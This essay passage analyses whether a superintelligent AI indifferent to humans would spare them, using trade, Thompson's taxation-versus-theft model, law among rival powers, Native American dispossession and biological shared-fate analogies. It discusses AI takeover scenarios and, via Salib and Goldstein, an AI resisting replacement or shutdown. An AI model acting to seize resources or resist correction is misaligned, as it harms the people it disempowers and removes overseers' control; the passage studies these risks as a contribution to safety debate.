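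Grace works out what ants would charge to clean the floor of a small cafeteria. A million ants eat about 2 kg of food a day, which is roughly $3 worth of sugar, so she supposes they might work for $5. She estimates that a colony can strip about 70 g of meat a day from a carcass and that the crumbs on the floor weigh less than 50 g, so the ants could manage the job. Light cleaning by humans costs about $35 an hour.

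According to Grace, this trade doesn't happen because humans and ants can't communicate. Nobody can tell the ants what to do or promise them sugar for doing it, and they might not remember a promise. Even a very simple bargain would be worth having, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. Humans and AIs can talk to each other, so the comparison with ants fails here.

Grace's figures also show how thin the ants' margin is. The colony would eat about forty times the weight of the crumbs it removed, and $5 buys between eight and nine minutes of a human cleaner's time, which may be long enough to sweep a small cafeteria. She chose this as one of the tasks ants would do worst, and they would do better working inside a pipe. A householder will pay the ants to leave only if the honey costs less than poison. C limits what the weak can charge for getting out of the way,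 and it falls as the strong become more capable.

Communication does not always lead to trade. Humans can teach a dog dozens of commands and reward it for obeying, but they own the dog and decide whether it breeds.

Nate Soares of MIRI answered Grace in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), arguing that a sufficiently capable AI stops trading with humans once it can rearrange their atoms into better trading partners. He thinks humans are probably not the best partners that could be made from the same matter. He says people keep cows partly because they cannot yet turn the same materials into something more useful, and that the number of cows may collapse once laboratories can grow meat.

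The argument doesn't depend on technology that can rearrange matter so freely, which some readers doubt will ever exist. Tractors replaced horses without being made from them. A replacement only has to do the same work using less land, energy and attention than the worker.

Grace largely accepts this conclusion, and expects that humans will eventually be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to humans if the two could talk. But she points out that this needn't coincide with AI becoming very powerful, and humans might keep some niche uses for a while. An AI that took control before it could replace human workers would have a selfish reason to keep them alive until it could.

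### Thompson's model

Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, argues in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) that usefulness can protect humans for much longer than that. He grants the pessimists most of their assumptions. His AI gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips, and humans own the zinc. He then removes the humans' defences one by one.

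At the start, humans can still punish the AI. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and gets away with it, less well if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals the zinc and then loses it along with, say, some of its electricity supply. Humans will punish a theft if they would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it. If they would lose 8 from the theft and 5 from punishing it, they punish, so the AI expects this and buys the zinc. If they would lose only 3 from the theft, they tolerate it. An AI that understood this could presumably steal a little at a time. This defence relies on P, and therefore on laws that somebody can enforce.

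Next, Thompson makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength, each with its own territory. People who lose everything to one AI can flee to another, taking with them part of their capacity to produce zinc. The local AI then has a reason to "skim", taking so little that people prefer to stay. The threat of leaving works only if the rival would take less, which Thompson thinks could happen if, for example, it needed less zinc or was more benevolent. The rival must also have a use for human workers, because refugees can bring their skills but not the mine, and otherwise it has no reason to let them in.

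The third case has a single AI and no way out. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), which compares two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A stationary bandit controls one territory and robs the same people every year, so he takes only part of what they have and protects them from other robbers. Olson calls the stationary bandit's stake in his subjects' future output an encompassing interest.

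Suppose people would produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year if nobody taxed them, and one tonne less for every percentage point of tax. A 50% tax would bring the ruler 25 tonnes, an 80% tax 16, and a 100% tax nothing. A purely selfish ruler would therefore set the tax at 50%.

Thompson's AI chooses between taxing people every year and stealing everything once. Let S be its one-time gain from stealing, T the yearly tax, and s its yearly income after stealing, when people have little reason to produce. Let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one unit of zinc a year from now. Taxing for ever is worth

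$$T + \delta T + \delta^2 T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-\delta}$$

and stealing is worth S now plus s in every later year, so the AI taxes if

$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \geq S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), and so

$$\delta \geq \frac{S-T}{S-s}$$

Skimming in the case with rivals obeys the same condition, with s as what the AI still collects after some people have fled.

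If S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the threshold is 6/9, or 2/3, which corresponds to an interest rate of 50% a year. Almost any investor is more patient than that. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because it can keep backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

Suppose instead s is 5, because the AI puts its own machines in the mine and on the land that used to feed the miners. The threshold becomes 6/5, which no discount factor can reach, since δ is always less than 1.

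| Discount factor | Taxing for ever | Stealing, s = 1 | Stealing, s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| 2/3 | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 19 | 55 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 109 | 505 |

A more patient AI has a stronger reason to spare its taxpayers if the tax (T) yields more than the AI's own use of the resources would (s), as when s is 1. If s is larger than T, as when s is 5, more patience gives the AI a stronger reason to get rid of them. Thompson assumes that T is larger than s.

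A long life may not make an AI patient either. If its factories could double in size every year, a unit of zinc today would be worth two next year, so the AI's discount factor would be about 0.5 however long it expected to live. With s = 1, it would then steal.

Thompson also warns against a proposal to make AIs safer by giving them short-sighted goals. The proposal's reasoning is that a short-sighted AI has less reason to seek power, but in his model a powerful short-sighted AI takes everything at once. This result also depends on s. Suppose the AI can tax the humans, steal as before with s = 1, or steal and also spend 20 on machines that bring in 5 a year. It now steals if δ is below 2/3 and replaces the humans if δ is above 14/15, so the humans are safe only if δ is between those values, where the AI taxes them.

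In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has no long-term stake, perhaps because many AIs are competing for the same zinc and each may get only one chance to take it. He takes his answer from the economist Peter Leeson's work on traders and bandits in precolonial west central Africa. If people stockpile zinc for sale, the AI steals it. So they produce only enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. Let E be the AI's gain from trade, I its gain from leaving humans alone and doing something else, and β its discount factor for the wait between payment and delivery. The AI pays if βE ≥ I. With E = 6 and I = 3, it pays as long as β is at least 1/2. If it is less patient, it ignores the humans, who go on living at subsistence level.

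Thompson describes each case as worse for humans than the last, but in his own ranking of outcomes, people do better selling on credit than paying tax. The arrangement works because nobody can steal what doesn't exist yet. But the land under a subsistence farm and the ore beneath it already exist, so people can't withhold them by refusing to dig.

### Whether humans would yield more than their replacements

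Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. This omits the case where s exceeds T, in which patience doesn't prevent that outcome. His model therefore depends on humans yielding more than anything the AI could replace them with.

He defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. Even if the AI is better than humans at producing zinc, its processing power may be more valuable for interstellar engineering or designing nanomachines. The AI would then benefit more from letting humans produce the zinc.

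This would be a good reply if the only alternative to a human miner were the AI's own attention. But digging up zinc doesn't take a superintelligence, and the AI could give the job to simple machines that use very little of its processing power. Farmers also had better things to do than pull ploughs, so they used horses and later replaced them with tractors. Gans argued that an AI might avoid building helpers it could not control, but Thompson explicitly sets that possibility aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control its helpers. Such an AI would compare the food, land and energy that a human miner and a mining robot each need.

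The assumption might hold for a time. Humans already exist, repair themselves, and run a working economy, while an AI would have to build its robots before it could use them. Early on, T could easily be larger than s. But T depends on what humans can do, which changes slowly, while s depends on the AI's technology, which the AI has good reason to improve.

Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans but harms them as a side effect, for instance by pollution. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could bribe it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But they would need to offer something that the AI wanted and could not get more cheaply elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to trying to raise $77 by selling an Oreo to the billionaire Bernard Arnault, who may like Oreos but can buy one in a shop for much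 less.

### Kept, but kept badly

Even where V is large enough for the strong to keep the weak alive, the weak may not live well. The AI in the taxation case never trades honestly, because it always gains more by taking part of the zinc than by paying for it. In the invented example with the 50% tax, people keep 25 of the 100 tonnes they could have produced. This is extraction, like a beekeeper taking honey from a hive, and most farm animals live under some version of it.

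Thompson says openly that his argument covers slavery. An AI that owned humans would be a "rational slave-owner", and if it were patient it would give them food, healthcare and education wherever this raised the total it could extract. He takes some comfort from this because torture reduces output, which would leave the AI no reason for gratuitous cruelty. But self-interest rules out only cruelty that reduces output, so the AI would still have a reason to frighten people if fear made them work harder.

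Usefulness also protects individuals rather than the whole population. The AI has a reason to keep a miner who produces more than he uses, and to raise enough children to replace him. It has no such reason to feed him once he is too old to work, unless the other miners would work less if it let him starve. And if the AI needs only a million miners, V gives it no reason to keep the other eight billion people.

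## The view that other powers and laws protect the weak

A population that is useless to the strong may still be safe if someone would punish whoever harmed it. In the restraint inequality, P is this expected penalty. In Thompson's model, the weak could sometimes punish a theft themselves or flee to a rival ruler. A population that can do neither has to rely on other strong powers and the laws those powers keep among themselves.

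### Hume's powerless creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who live among humans but are so inferior in body and mind that they could "never, upon the highest provocation, make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. In his view, they could own nothing, because they would have to hand over whatever we wanted.

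This conclusion follows from Hume's view that rules of property are conventions people adopt because they are useful. He supports this view with examples of situations in which the rules would be useless. *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice* (Cruise, 2020) goes through these examples. Nobody divides up the air, because there is plenty for everyone. After a shipwreck, a survivor may grab whatever keeps him afloat, whoever owns it. Rules against robbing creatures who can't retaliate would be equally useless to the strong, since robbing them causes the strong no trouble. Hume says that only our compassion and kindness would hold us back, so only wL is left on the right side of the inequality.

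Hume was thinking more about possessions than people. In an earlier book, he claimed that nobody gains by depriving others of the advantages of their bodies. The teacher who wrote Pomona College's course notes on Hume was shocked by this claim, since Hume must have known about slavery. Powerless creatures who were able to work could lose their freedom as well as their belongings.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are equal by nature because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", either by a secret plot or by joining with others. H. L. A. Hart made a similar point in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Even the strongest person has to sleep, so nobody can dominate everyone else for long without help, and everyone has a reason to accept rules of mutual restraint. A balance of power close enough that each side can hurt the other if wronged is called rough equality.

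A superintelligence would not sleep, and if it kept copies in several data centres, it would survive the kind of plot Hobbes described. So neither argument gives it a reason to accept restraint towards humans.

### What the strong owe and what they will do

Many philosophers reject rough equality as a condition of justice, because the weak seem to need justice most. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum objects to a tradition, from Hobbes to John Rawls, that treats justice as an agreement among equals. She argues, as Limongi reports in *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume* (2025), that it leaves out animals, people with disabilities and countries without resources. Allen Buchanan, whom Cruise quotes, worries that this tradition would allow people to test bullets on anyone who contributes nothing to society.

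Hume may not have meant anything so harsh. Cruise argues that he makes justice depend on whether the two sides need each other, not on whether they are equally strong. One reason is that Hume says a being so self-sufficient that it needs nobody would also be incapable of justice. Another is that many animals are as strong as humans, yet Hume excludes them from justice. This second reason is weaker, because Hume's creatures are inferior in mind as well as in body. But even if Cruise is right, the weak would lose the protection of justice when the strong stopped needing them, as farmers stopped needing horses.

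Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, offers a milder reading of Hume. Adults make laws that give rights to children, who had no part in making them, so the conventions of the strong might also cover the weak. On this reading, Hume means only that the weak can't depend on that protection. Limongi points out that the powerless species is hypothetical, and doubts that any real group fits it. Hume thought that people catch the feelings of those they live with, so the strong would always feel some of the resentment of the weak. Limongi concludes that Hume is discussing how far a society with rules of justice extends them, and that a society can extend them further as it becomes more civilised.

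Hume's own examples partly support this. He wrote that Europeans, because of their great superiority over the "Indians", had been tempted to throw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He disapproved, but his argument would lead one to expect this behavior. His other human example is women. He thought men, when united, were strong enough everywhere to keep women in something like slavery, but women could usually break up the alliance. So a weaker group can sometimes protect itself by dividing the stronger one.

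Nussbaum and Buchanan argue about what the strong owe the weak. The restraint inequality concerns what the strong will do, which can be different. Even if taking humans' land would be a terrible injustice, that would stop a superintelligence only if it cared about injustice or somebody enforced the rule against it. If Hume is right that the strong owe the weak no justice, other powers might still protect the weak for their own reasons.

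### Law among the strong

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers many strong and many weak parties, whereas *We Don't Trade With Ants* and most of the arguments about usefulness compare one of each. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it wants until another coalition replaces it, and the fighting leaves the parties worse off on average. Law ends this if most of the powerful commit in advance to side with whoever is being dominated, because anyone who attacks a weaker party then faces a much stronger opponent.

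The essay gives two reasons why such an arrangement could last even among agents without any kindness. First, breaking it is hard to organise, because conspirators need a majority, and the more agents they approach, the more likely it is that someone reports them. Second, if a majority robs a minority and gets away with it, everyone learns that this can be done, and some members of the majority may be the next victims.

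An invented example shows how much the precedent can deter. Suppose five AIs are equally strong and own 20 units each, while humans own 10 units and can't fight. If the AIs rob the humans together, each AI gains 2. But later, three of the AIs may rob the other two. They seize 40 units, and the fighting destroys half of them, so each winner gains 20/3 and each loser loses 20. An AI that doesn't know which side it will be on expects to gain

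$$\frac{3}{5}\times\frac{20}{3}-\frac{2}{5}\times 20=4-8=-4$$

If robbing the humans raises the chance of this later fight by q, each AI expects to lose 4q from the precedent. The AIs therefore leave the humans alone if q is above 1/2, even though none of them cares about humans.

The loss of 4 is each AI's share of what the fighting destroys. If the fighting destroyed nothing, the winners' gains would equal the losers' losses, and an AI that didn't mind risk would ignore the precedent. An AI that is sure of being among the winners also has nothing to fear, and three such AIs are a majority. The argument therefore holds only if the powers expect a conflict to be destructive and don't know who would win it.

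In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that people should worry less about giving robots the right values and more about sharing good law with them. He compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell. They look for low prices and safety from theft, and they don't check how the inhabitants answer surveys about their values. Hanson expects that humans could live comfortably on the income from their property if the same law kept the peace among robots and between robots and humans.

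Foreign pensioners are usually safe even where they can't vote, which supports Hanson. However, they bring money that benefits the country, and their own governments may protest if someone robs them. The country's citizens also have a selfish reason to keep pensions safe, because they expect to grow old. Robots would not have that reason to protect humans, because they don't expect to become human.

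*How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are* replies to Hanson that an AI that wanted people to be happy would do far more for them than one that only traded with them. This is true, but it doesn't show that law is useless, because law is supposed to protect people when the attempt to give AIs good values has failed.

### Rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the current status of AIs as property makes conflict more likely. For example, a company that finds its AI shares only 40% of its goals will want to replace it with one that shares 80%. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to shut it down. They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace to war.

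They consider three ways for the law to help. The first is to punish AIs that misbehave, but this would do little to deter an AI that already expects to be switched off. The second is to give AIs a right not to be switched off arbitrarily. But humans couldn't credibly promise to respect this right as AIs grew more capable, and it would benefit AIs only at the expense of humans. The third, which they favour, is to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can. Humans might then give an AI computing power in exchange for a cure for cancer. Each trade would benefit both sides, and destroying the other side would end the trade.

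The effect is clearer with some invented payoffs. The first number in each cell is for humans and the second is for the AI.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, attacking is always better, since it yields 5 rather than 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 rather than 0 against an attacker. Now suppose peaceful trade is worth another 4 to each side, so both get 7 if both keep the peace. Attacking a peaceful opponent is now worse than keeping the peace. But attacking is still the best response to an attack, so each side needs some trust in the other. If p is the chance that the other side keeps the peace, keeping the peace yields 7p on average and attacking yields 5p + (1 − p). Keeping the peace is better if p is above 1/3. So trade makes peace possible in this example but doesn't guarantee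 it.

Salib and Goldstein don't think a contract would stop humans and AIs from destroying each other, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Their proposal therefore relies on the gains from trade, which belong to V, and it fails if humans eventually have nothing to sell. They expect human labour to keep its value for longer than many people think, partly because of comparative advantage. Their model also requires AIs to be only moderately powerful. It is more convincing for AIs that could do humans great harm but would suffer badly in a war than for an AI that could win easily.

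Goldstein and Salib are more optimistic about the distant future. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that markets and democracy would still work well after AI has transformed the economy. One of their arguments comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who explain why a rich elite might give poor people the vote. When a revolt threatens, the elite can promise to share its wealth, but the poor know that it may break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving them the vote makes the promise credible because the vote is much harder to take back.

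This explanation works only if the poor are dangerous at least some of the time. Goldstein and Salib concede that the chance of revolution might fall to zero, but they reply that new weapons could instead make ordinary citizens more dangerous, and that poor AI agents might also demand a share of the wealth. Demands from AIs would do little to protect humans, since an elite that feared a revolt by AIs would have a reason to share with the AIs and not with humans.

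*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, raises the related worry that a state living on taxes from AI would no longer need its citizens. Goldstein and Salib answer that citizens would own the AIs and could shut down production or refuse to pay taxes. This threat is credible only while the AIs obey their owners, so it can protect citizens from a government but not from the AIs.

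They also point out that no institution in history has had uncontested economic and military power over the whole world, and that elections and divided government help prevent it. But a stronger population can consume a weaker one by dominating only the place where the weaker one lives, provided nobody outside steps in.

### Rules that leave the weak out

The strong can also keep the peace among themselves with rules that protect only the strong. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* acknowledges this danger. An obvious line between robbers and their victims makes robbery easier to organise, because everyone can guess who will join in. It also removes the robbers' fear of being next, since robberies on one side of the line needn't lead to robberies on the other.

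According to the essay, the safety of groups such as left-handed people should not reassure us. Most people wouldn't want to rob them anyway, so their safety may be due to empathy rather than law. Groups that the majority dislikes or ignores are a better test. The essay suggests that even these groups are usually much better off than they would be without law, but this is a guess that isn't based on a close study of any case.

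The dispossession of Indigenous peoples in North America is hard to reconcile with the view that laws protect the weak, because the United States had courts, a constitution and strong protection for private property throughout. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), two non-Native parties disputed a piece of land. One traced its title to purchases from the Illinois and Piankeshaw peoples, and the other had bought from the federal government. Chief Justice John Marshall ruled for the government's buyer. He held that European discovery had given the discovering nation the sole right to acquire land from its inhabitants, who kept only a right to live on it. The right to acquire the land belonged to the United States after independence, so Native nations could sell to only one buyer, which lowered the price.

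Marshall also explained where the rule came from. The European powers all wanted land in America and needed a principle to keep them from going to war with each other over it. So they made property rules among themselves, as the argument from law would lead us to expect. But these rules settled which power could take the land and did not protect the people living there.

When a court did side with the weak, it couldn't always enforce its decision. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Soldiers nevertheless drove most of the Cherokee west in 1838, and thousands died. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Court decided that Congress could break its treaties with Native nations.

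In 1887, when the wars with Native nations were almost over, Congress passed the General Allotment Act, which divided reservations into private plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. Native nations held about 138 million acres that year and about 48 million in 1934. They lost nearly two-thirds of their land in those 47 years, mostly through sales and legal procedures.

The settlers who had benefited from the precedent didn't lose their own farms to it either, because the law distinguished their titles from Native ones. As late as 1955, in *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that the Constitution didn't require the government to pay a group of Tlingit in Alaska for timber it had sold from their land, because Congress had never formally recognised their ownership. The government would have had to pay for timber taken from a settler's farm.

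Law did help Native nations to some extent. The United States acquired much of their land by treaty and usually paid something for it, and some of the treaties still protect fishing rights and reservations. But overall, their case is strong evidence against the idea that property rules the strong follow among themselves will automatically extend to the weak.

Rivalry among the strong seems to have helped more. While Britain and France competed for the continent, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) could bargain with each by threatening to favour the other. France lost its mainland colonies in 1763, and Britain stopped supporting its Native allies after the War of 1812. When Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, no outside power was left to oppose it. This timing fits the view that protection depends on rivalry among the strong, but it doesn't prove that the loss of allies caused the removals,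 since settlers were also arriving in growing numbers.

### When other powers would protect humans

P is large only if no single power is stronger than all the others together and enough of the others have a reason to act. The number of AIs is not enough to tell whether these conditions hold, because a thousand copies of one AI with the same goal may act as a single power, and none of them would fear being the next target.

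Even AIs with different goals may need law less than humans do. The University of Oxford's announcement of the lecture *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024) argues that rules are valuable to people partly because people forget things, play favourites and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. AIs that coordinated easily could also organise a robbery more easily, unless they were equally good at detecting each other's plots.

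Some of the conditions depend on choices people can make now. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that humans and robots live among each other and share the institutions that keep the peace, so that many alliances include both. An AI that robbed humans would then also harm the AIs that were their partners or had invested in their companies. A separate legal system for AIs would instead divide the two groups, much as the line between Native land and settlers' land did. This is an argument for giving AIs ordinary property rights, though those rights would also let AIs accumulate wealth they could later use against humans.

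Finally, a population is easier to protect if it can hold out until help arrives, and buying whatever is cheapest can weaken this ability. Suppose a town closes its power station because an AI sells electricity for slightly less. The town saves money each year, but the AI can now threaten to cut off its power, and the town's accounts don't show this loss of bargaining power. Some critics of free trade make the same point about American manufacturing, since part of the US military's supply chain now runs through China. Trade can also make both sides reluctant to fight, as Salib and Goldstein expect, but this works less well if only one side could manage without the other.

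Thomas Jefferson described how to use such dependence in an 1803 letter to William Henry Harrison, governor of the Indiana Territory. He wrote that the government would be glad to see influential Native people run into debt at its trading houses, because when they owed more than they could pay, they became willing to settle the debt by giving up land.

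## The view that parts of one system share a fate

The restraints discussed so far all apply to a stronger population that could survive without the weaker one. A brain, however, can't survive without its body. The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses between a fifth and a quarter of the energy the body burns at rest, yet a well-fed brain doesn't consume the heart or the liver. If the same reason applied to an AI and the people around it, humans would be safe even from an AI that gave no weight to their losses.

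### What a starving brain takes from the body

The physician George Cahill, who studied starvation for decades, explains in *Survival in starvation* (1998) why the brain is hard to feed. It can't store fuel, partly because the skull leaves it no room to expand. The barrier between the blood and the brain keeps out fatty acids, the main fuel from body fat. So the brain normally runs on glucose, and the liver stores only about a day's supply. Humans can convert almost no fatty acid into glucose, so much of the rest has to come from muscle.

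When a person fasts, blood glucose falls and the pancreas releases less insulin. Muscles then break down some of their protein into amino acids, which the liver turns into glucose. *Ketosis* (Cahill, Aoki and Ruderman, 1973) puts the loss at about 75 g of protein a day for a man who has fasted for a day or two. The body has no spare protein, because every molecule already does some other job. Once a third to a half of the muscle protein has gone, the breathing muscles are too weak to clear the lungs, and the person dies of pneumonia.

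A starving brain partly consumes its body. An adult has about 7 kg of protein, and losing 75 g a day would use up a third of it in 31 days. But people of normal weight can live for two months or more without food, because the liver also turns fat into ketone bodies, small soluble molecules that can enter the brain.

Owen, Morgan and colleagues (1967), in *Brain Metabolism during Fasting*, measured the brain's fuel use in three obese patients who had fasted for 38 to 41 days. They compared the blood entering the brain with the blood leaving it. The patients' brains burned about 24 g of glucose a day instead of the usual 110 to 145 g. Ketone bodies accounted for about 58% of the oxygen needed to burn the brain's fuel. A more recent review, *The multifaceted roles of ketones in physiology*, puts ketones' share of the brain's energy at roughly 70%. The patients did no worse on psychological tests.

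The glucose figure relies on single measurements of blood flow in two of the patients, but the nitrogen in the patients' urine supports it. The body excretes nitrogen when it burns protein. The patients excreted 3.72 g of nitrogen a day, which corresponds to about 23 g of protein, less than a third of the early rate. At 23 g a day, a third of the body's protein would last 101 days, so a person of normal weight would probably run out of fat first.

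A substitute can protect or endanger the weak, depending on whether it replaces what the strong take from them or the work they do. Ketone bodies protect muscle by giving the brain another fuel, which makes muscle worth less as fuel and so lowers R in the restraint inequality. Tractors endangered horses by replacing their work, which lowered V.

Some animals preserve muscle better than humans do when they fast. Black bears in winter, nesting emperor penguins and nursing elephant seals fast for long periods without any detectable loss of nitrogen in their urine. Their brains are small for their bodies, and Cahill reckons that glycerol, a by-product of burning fat, supplies all the glucose those brains need. Humans keep losing a little muscle for as long as they starve, for reasons physiologists haven't settled.

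When food is restricted, the brain shrinks less than the rest of the body. According to *The corpulent phenotype*, Marie Krieger found about a century ago that starvation reduced the weight of the heart, liver and kidneys by roughly 40% and that of the brain by less than 2%. *Brain More Resistant to Energy Restriction Than Body* (Sprengell, Kubera and Peters, 2021) reviewed 13 studies, nearly all on rats and mice. The brain measurements changed by between +0.3% and −8.6%, and the body measurements by between −11% and −40%. In the only human study, women who dieted for about 13 weeks lost 11% of their weight, but their brains didn't shrink.

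This review tested the "Selfish Brain" theory, which Peters had proposed earlier and which holds that the brain secures its own energy before everything else. The organ weights fit the theory, but they are weak evidence that the brain controls how energy is distributed, because an organ with no fuel store has less to lose. *The effects of graded levels of calorie restriction*, a study of mice, suggests that the order in which a hungry body draws on its organs may partly reflect how easily it can regrow them.

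### Why it stops short of ruin

A brain that depleted the heart would die with it. Neurons can't foresee this, though, and they don't control how fast the muscles break down. Natural selection presumably produced the restraint on what the brain takes from other organs. Apart from occasional mutations, all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and those genes reach the next generation only through the germ line, the cells that become eggs or sperm. If a gene made the brain take more glucose at the expense of the breathing muscles, and the body died early as a result, the copies of that gene in the eggs or sperm would die too.

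This arrangement had to evolve, because the distant ancestors of animal cells lived alone. In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described the steps by which independent organisms merged into larger ones as major evolutionary transitions. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a group to count as a new individual. Its members must be unable to reproduce outside it, and there must be so little conflict among them that the group behaves as if it had a single purpose. Many cooperative groups fail at least one condition.

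| Group | Members can't reproduce outside it | Negligible conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Cells of an animal | Yes | Yes |
| Honeybee colony | Yes | Yes |
| *Melipona* bee colony | Yes | No |
| Social aphids | No | Yes |
| Slime mould | No | No |
| Human society | No | No |

Members of a group can need each other and still come into conflict. In *Melipona* bee colonies, 5% to 14% of individuals try to become queens, far more than the colony can use.

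### How parts stop competing

An animal avoids most of this conflict by starting life as a single fertilised egg. All its cells descend from that egg, so a cell that helps another to reproduce passes on its own genes just as well as if it had reproduced itself. Biologists express this with a version of Hamilton's rule. Let B be the number of offspring that a cell adds to the group by helping, and C the number it gives up by not reproducing. Selection favours helping if

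$$r_h B > r_o C$$

where $r_h$ is the cell's relatedness to the offspring it helps to produce and $r_o$ its relatedness to its own. Both equal 1 in a clone, so helping wins whenever B is larger than C. For example, a cell that could leave 2 offspring alone or add 3 by helping should help. Now suppose the group formed from cells that met by chance, and $r_h$ is only 0.5. Helping is then worth 1.5, and the cell does better alone.

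A larger benefit doesn't solve the problem. If helping added 5 offspring, it would be worth 2.5 to the cell, and the cell would join in. But it would still gain more by passing on its own genes than by helping its neighbours pass on theirs. Slime moulds form when cells crawl together, and selection among those cells favours cheats. As West and colleagues point out, permanent multicellular life has arisen only where daughter cells stayed together after dividing.

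Parts also stop competing when they lose the ability to live alone. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy from food, descend from free-living bacteria but can't reproduce without the rest of the cell. Such dependence can grow by accident. In a small population of microbes inside a host, chance can remove genes that are only mildly useful. If the host then takes over the missing function, the microbes can't live without the host. Hosts lose functions too. Some worms can no longer excrete their own waste and rely on bacteria inside them to process it.

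Honeybees need a further mechanism, because a worker can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. A worker shares more genes with her own sons (relatedness 0.5) than with the queen's sons, her brothers (0.25), so she gains by laying. But the other workers can eat her eggs. Whether this benefits them depends on how many males the queen has mated with. If she mated once, all the workers are full sisters, and each is more closely related to a sister's son (0.375) than to a brother. If she mated with ten males equally, only a tenth of the other workers are full sisters. The rest are half-sisters, whose sons have a relatedness of only 0.125. The average is then

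$$0.1\times 0.375+0.9\times 0.125=0.15$$

which is less than 0.25, so it pays each worker to destroy the others' eggs and raise the queen's sons instead. Biologists call this worker policing. In honeybees it works so well that laying is hardly worth a worker's effort.

Researchers disagree about how much policing contributed to the origin of such colonies. West and colleagues think its role was limited, because worker castes evolved in species whose queens mated only once, and queens began mating with several males later. Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, replies that even these early colonies had conflicts to settle. A worker who replaced the queen would rear her own offspring instead of her siblings, and she is equally related to both (0.5). The old queen, however, would get grandchildren (0.25) instead of children (0.5).

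### Cancer and selfish genes

A cancer begins when mutations let a line of cells divide without the usual limits. Its genes then differ from the matching genes in the eggs or sperm, so, as Bourke explains, the cancer and the body no longer have the same evolutionary interests. The cancer still needs the body, and nearly always dies with it. But the cells that divide fastest come to outnumber the others, even if this later kills the body. Cancer is a counterexample to the idea that nothing will destroy what it depends on.

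Selfish genetic elements cause conflict even without new mutations in the body. These stretches of DNA spread even though they don't help the organism and may harm it. Some insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and others get into more than half of the eggs or sperm. In some plants, genes outside the cell nucleus prevent pollen from forming. Plants usually pass these genes on through seeds rather than pollen, so the loss of pollen doesn't reduce their spread.

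Bodies suppress most of these conflicts, or they would not last long enough for anyone to study. The surviving examples may therefore be unrepresentative. Bourke points out that lineages overwhelmed by internal conflict would have died out, so biologists see mainly the successes.

### The sea squirt's brain

Sharing a fate protects the genes that the parts have in common, but not every part. A popular example is the sea squirt, which supposedly swims until it finds a rock, settles there for life, and then eats its own brain because it no longer needs one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett told this story in *Consciousness Explained* (1991).

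The story is about half true. The sea squirt larva looks like a tadpole and uses a tiny brain to sense light and gravity and to steer. After it attaches itself to a surface, its body breaks down and reabsorbs the tail and much of the larval nervous system. It then grows a new small brain suited to an adult life of filtering seawater, and some cells from the larval brain help to form it.

Even so, many of the neurons that steered the larva disappear once it stops swimming. The sea squirt loses none of its genes, because the remaining cells carry the same ones. A human who died because a larger system no longer needed him would find little comfort in his genes surviving in others.

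### Humans, other species and AI

West and colleagues judge mutual dependence by whether the members of a particular group could still reproduce if the group broke up. They don't count a lion's need for zebras, or a zebra's need for grass, because every organism depends on others in this way. Lions and zebras breed separately, so a lion that eats a zebra has no fewer cubs as a result.

By this test, humans don't share a fate with most other species, although they need many of them. Even gut bacteria meet neither condition. Leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they farm pass, and a young queen takes a piece of her mother's fungus when she leaves to found a colony. Human farmers, however, can switch from wheat to rice and have just as many children. They treat crops and livestock more the way certain squid treat the glowing bacteria they keep as camouflage, getting rid of any that don't glow and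 so aren't useful.

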